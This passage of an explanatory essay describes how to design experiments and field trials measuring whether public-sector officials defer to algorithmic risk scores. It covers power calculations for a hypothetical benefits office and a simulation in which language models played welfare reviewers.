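Experiments that attribute the same advice to either an expert or an algorithm measure only how much more participants defer to the algorithm than to the expert. Measuring the advice's total influence also requires a group that gets no advice, which the Dutch experiments on dismissing teachers lacked.

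Researchers can ask officials for a judgement before and after they see the algorithm's output. This can reveal changes in opposite directions, which an agreement rate does not show. Because people may defend a first answer, researchers should ask only a random half of the officials for one and compare the final decisions of the two halves.

The extra questions also take time. Fribourg's caseworkers largely refused to fill in the experiment's questionnaire until their supervisors made it almost compulsory, and only 37 per cent of cases had a second estimate to compare with the first.

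Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also suggest priming, which means bringing a belief to mind just before the task. For example, some officials might read a news report about fraud by self-employed people and then see high scores for self-employed and employed claimants. If the report makes them follow the scores more often for self-employed claimants only, the belief is probably a cause of selective adherence. But the report might make officials refuse self-employed people whatever their score, so the experiment needs a group that reads the report and sees no scores.

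### Evidence from real offices

Randomly hiding the output in real cases is the most direct way to measure A0 under normal working conditions. It measures the total effect of showing the output, but not why that effect occurs.

Researchers have already used this method in welfare. The research network J-PAL describes a Swiss trial from 2005 in which about half of the caseworkers in 21 employment offices got software that recommended programmes for job seekers. According to Rambjer, the trial found no significant difference in employment, because caseworkers mostly did not follow the recommendations. Trials therefore need to record what officials decide as well as what happens to the people concerned. They could also record how staff feel about the tool. In *Creating a workforce of fatigued cynics?*, Döring, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2024) used a randomised trial at a Danish unemployment insurance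 fund to test whether introducing an algorithmic tool made employees cynical about change and tired of it.

If an agency won't randomise, researchers can compare people just above and just below a cut-off, as Albright did in Kentucky. This shows how a recommendation affects borderline cases, but not clear ones.

Sweden's employment service would suit this method well. Its caseworkers see the recommendation but not the score, so they can't tell that someone who scored 0.19 or 0.21 was close to the cut-off, which was 0.20 for most people in 2022. On 8 September that year, the agency also raised the cut-off for people who had been unemployed for more than 180 days, so some people with the same score and the same length of unemployment got different recommendations before and after that date. But caseworkers can move someone across the cut-off by correcting the person's details and running the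 algorithm again, so researchers would have to use the score from before any correction.

System logs show how long an official had a case open and which documents she clicked on. If she accepted a drafted refusal after 40 seconds without opening the medical report, she can't have checked the draft against it. But an official who opened the report may not have read it, and experienced officials work quickly. Average times are therefore most useful for comparing randomly chosen groups.

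An agency's records can sometimes reveal officials' motives. Swedish caseworkers had to give a reason when they rejected a recommendation for help with job searching, and they gave one 3,161 times. Rambjer looked at people whom caseworkers had left to search alone because they seemed likely to find work, and found that they found work more often than people chosen at random would have. This suggests that caseworkers did worse than the algorithm partly because they had other aims, not only because they predicted badly.

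In the same records, caseworkers gave no reasons when they agreed, and the agency kept no single record of the final decision. Rambjer had to infer the decision, often from whether the person started a programme within three months.

Interviews can uncover behaviour that nobody thought to measure, though they can't show how common it is. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), a case study of an American child welfare agency, found that caseworkers who lacked autonomy gamed an algorithm to produce the outcome they wanted. Researchers who measured only how often caseworkers' decisions matched the algorithm's output would count these cases as agreement.

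### A trial for a benefits office

Suppose a benefits office is considering a tool that scores each claim from 1 to 10 for the chance of a serious error. An official can pay a claim at once or investigate it first, and the tool recommends investigating any claim that scores 7 or more. The office wants to know whether the tool would change decisions, and why.

The trial uses closed claims for which a panel of senior officials has already agreed on the right decision. Officials work through them on their normal software during working hours. Each official sees no output, the score alone, or the score with the recommendation. In each condition, half of the officials must write reasons when they reject the output, which makes six groups. Ferreira and Cermeño León similarly crossed two interventions in Peru, where they randomised suggested completion dates separately from how analysts received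 their cases.

It would be realistic to test how a duty to write reasons affects officials' willingness to disagree with a tool. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a scenario involving Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers on benefit eligibility. In it, a caseworker short of time may hesitate to disagree with Avola if she has to write a justification that quality assurance staff will check. A member of a civil society organisation suggested the scenario when considering what could go wrong, so it is not evidence that this happens.

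The requirement to write reasons complicates two of the six groups. Officials who see no output have nothing to reject, so they must write reasons in a random 30 per cent of claims, about as often as they would be likely to disagree with the recommendation. Officials who see only the score need to know which decisions count as rejecting it, and telling them reveals the recommendation. The study should therefore estimate the recommendation's effect from the groups that don't have to write reasons.

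The researchers replace the tool's output with a wrong one in one of every five claims. Officials must be able to discover the mistake. For example, the score might be high because the tool counted the same wage payment twice, which the payslip in the file would show. Suppose that 15 per cent of officials who see no output investigate such claims unnecessarily, compared with 45 per cent of those who see the wrong recommendation. The recommendation has then raised the rate of unnecessary investigations by a net 30 percentage points.

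The main outcome is how often officials' decisions agree with the algorithm's recommendation, including for officials who don't see it. The researchers also record how often officials follow right and wrong recommendations, how long they take, and whether they open the document that reveals the mistake. In a random quarter of claims, just before deciding, the official estimates the chance of an error.

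| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Score against no output, without written reasons | Learning from the score and anchoring on it |
| Recommendation against score alone, without written reasons | The effect of proposing an action |
| Written reasons against none, with a recommendation | The extra cost of disagreeing |
| Written reasons against none, with no output | Any general effect of having to explain decisions |
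| Wrong outputs against the same claims with no output | Following an output despite contrary evidence |

If adding a recommendation changes officials' decisions but not their estimates, they haven't learned anything about the claim from it. They may be following it to protect themselves from blame, or because they think the office wants them to comply. The trial could separate these motives by telling a random half of the officials that supervisors will see the recommendation when they review the decision.

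### How many officials would it take?

The office wants to detect a rise in the agreement rate from 70 to 76 per cent, roughly the change that the PSA produced in Dane County. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change, which give the 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

Claims per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.76 × 0.24) / 0.06²

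= 7.84 × 0.3924 / 0.0036 ≈ 855

This would be enough if every claim went to a different official. But some officials investigate far more than others, so 37 decisions by one person contain less information than 37 decisions by different people. The usual correction is to multiply by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of claims per official, and ρ is the share of the variation in agreement that comes from differences between officials. Fribourg's caseworkers averaged 37 cases each in the experiment. With m = 37 and ρ = 0.05, the multiplier is 2.8, and each group needs about 2,394 claims, or 65 officials.

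| ρ | Multiplier | Officials per group | Officials in all six groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.36 | 32 | 192 |
| 0.05 | 2.80 | 65 | 390 |
| 0.10 | 4.60 | 107 | 642 |

The value of ρ matters a great deal, but it is a guess until the office estimates it from past decisions. Fribourg could not run this trial with its 86 caseworkers, but Sweden probably could, since Rambjer's data alone include 892.

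The study could use fewer officials by showing each one all three displays in random order and varying only the duty to write reasons between officials. Each official would decide roughly 12 claims per display. With ρ at 0.05, the multiplier for the effect of written reasons falls to about 1.57, and 218 officials would be enough. As in the PSA trials, though, seeing scores on some claims may affect how officials decide the claims without them.

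Some of the planned comparisons would be less precise. Only a fifth of the claims have wrong outputs, so with 65 officials per group the trial could reliably detect only changes of about ten percentage points or more in how often officials follow wrong outputs. The office would need about twice as many officials in each group to subtract the general effect of writing reasons from its effect when there is a recommendation.

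Even a large trial on closed claims would tend to underestimate officials' fear of blame, because a mistake couldn't cost a claimant money or attract press coverage. If the results were promising, the office could then run a trial on live claims, with no planted mistakes, in which the software randomly hides the algorithm's output.

### Can language models play the officials?

Recruiting 390 officials is expensive, and one alternative is to simulate them. *A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge* (2026) simulates decisions about welfare eligibility. Four open-source language models played the reviewers, while equations tracked how the reviewers divided their attention and how much they trusted the tool. The simulation produced 16,070 decisions in 12 runs.

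The paper calls the mechanism it tests the "optimisation trap". If reviewers see a recommendation first, get condensed information and have many cases, they may check less and less while keeping their full legal authority. In the simulation, showing reviewers the recommendation before they had formed a provisional view lowered the rate at which they corrected errors in routine cases by 16.7 to 43.1 percentage points, depending on the model. Making the tool more accurate in routine cases also made reviewers more dependent on it in unusual ones, but only when they saw its advice first. That would be a serious problem in a real office, because an official's judgement is most likely to be needed in unusual cases.

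The simulation can't show whether real officials behave like this, and the paper describes its results as directional evidence, not estimates of human behaviour. The effect was more than twice as large in one model as in another, which suggests that it depends heavily on who or what plays the reviewer. The thousands of simulated decisions came from four models, so they are not equivalent to decisions by thousands of officials. The researchers wrote the equations for attention and trust, so those parts of the result depend on their assumptions about how trust grows.

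Language models also lack most of what constrains an official, such as a supervisor, a career to protect and the memory of a claimant they once misjudged. Their treatment of advice is unreliable too. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) tested whether eight models favoured a human expert or an algorithm when delegating a task, and found no consistent bias.

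The simulation is a useful source of hypotheses, and its hypothesis about timing is well worth testing on people. The two Colorado child protection studies suggest the opposite, since the teams that saw the score before deliberating seem to have benefited more from it, but the counties also differed in other ways. The benefits office could answer this question for its own staff by adding a group that records a provisional decision before seeing the recommendation.

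### Candid officials and fair trials

Officials who know that researchers are watching may behave as they think they should. This social desirability bias may explain the Dutch civil servants' leniency towards the teacher with a Moroccan name. Conjoint experiments reduce the bias because a surname attracts less attention when ten other details also vary. Studying logs and decisions from real cases reduces it further, although officials who know that the software is timing them may keep files open longer.

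The benefits trial has a similar problem with its planted mistakes. Officials who know about them will search harder than usual, but hiding them completely would seriously deceive the office's staff. The researchers could tell everyone that some files contain errors, without mentioning the tool, and explain the rest afterwards. This would probably make all six groups more careful, so officials would catch more mistakes than in ordinary work, but comparisons between the groups would still be informative. The office should also promise not to use the logs to assess individual officials, who might otherwise refuse to take part or change how they work because they are being watched.

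Randomising live claims is harder to justify, because the claimants have not agreed to it and could lose money. It is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether seeing the output improves decisions and the official keeps the power to decide either way. An agency that introduces an untested tool everywhere at once also takes risks with claimants, and it learns less than it would from randomising.

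These conditions rule out deliberately showing officials wrong outputs in live claims. Lee and colleagues consider it impermissible even to show officials a score deliberately made less favourable. In a live benefits trial, researchers could instead choose at random between two equally accurate models, as Lee and colleagues did in their admissions experiment.

Once a trial shows that a score protects children, an agency would also find it hard to justify hiding the score for years just to learn whether its staff are becoming dependent on it. It could instead ask workers for a provisional decision in a random sample of cases, then show them the score before they make the final one. Every family would still get the benefit of the score, and the provisional decisions would give a rough measure of how the workers now judge cases without it.
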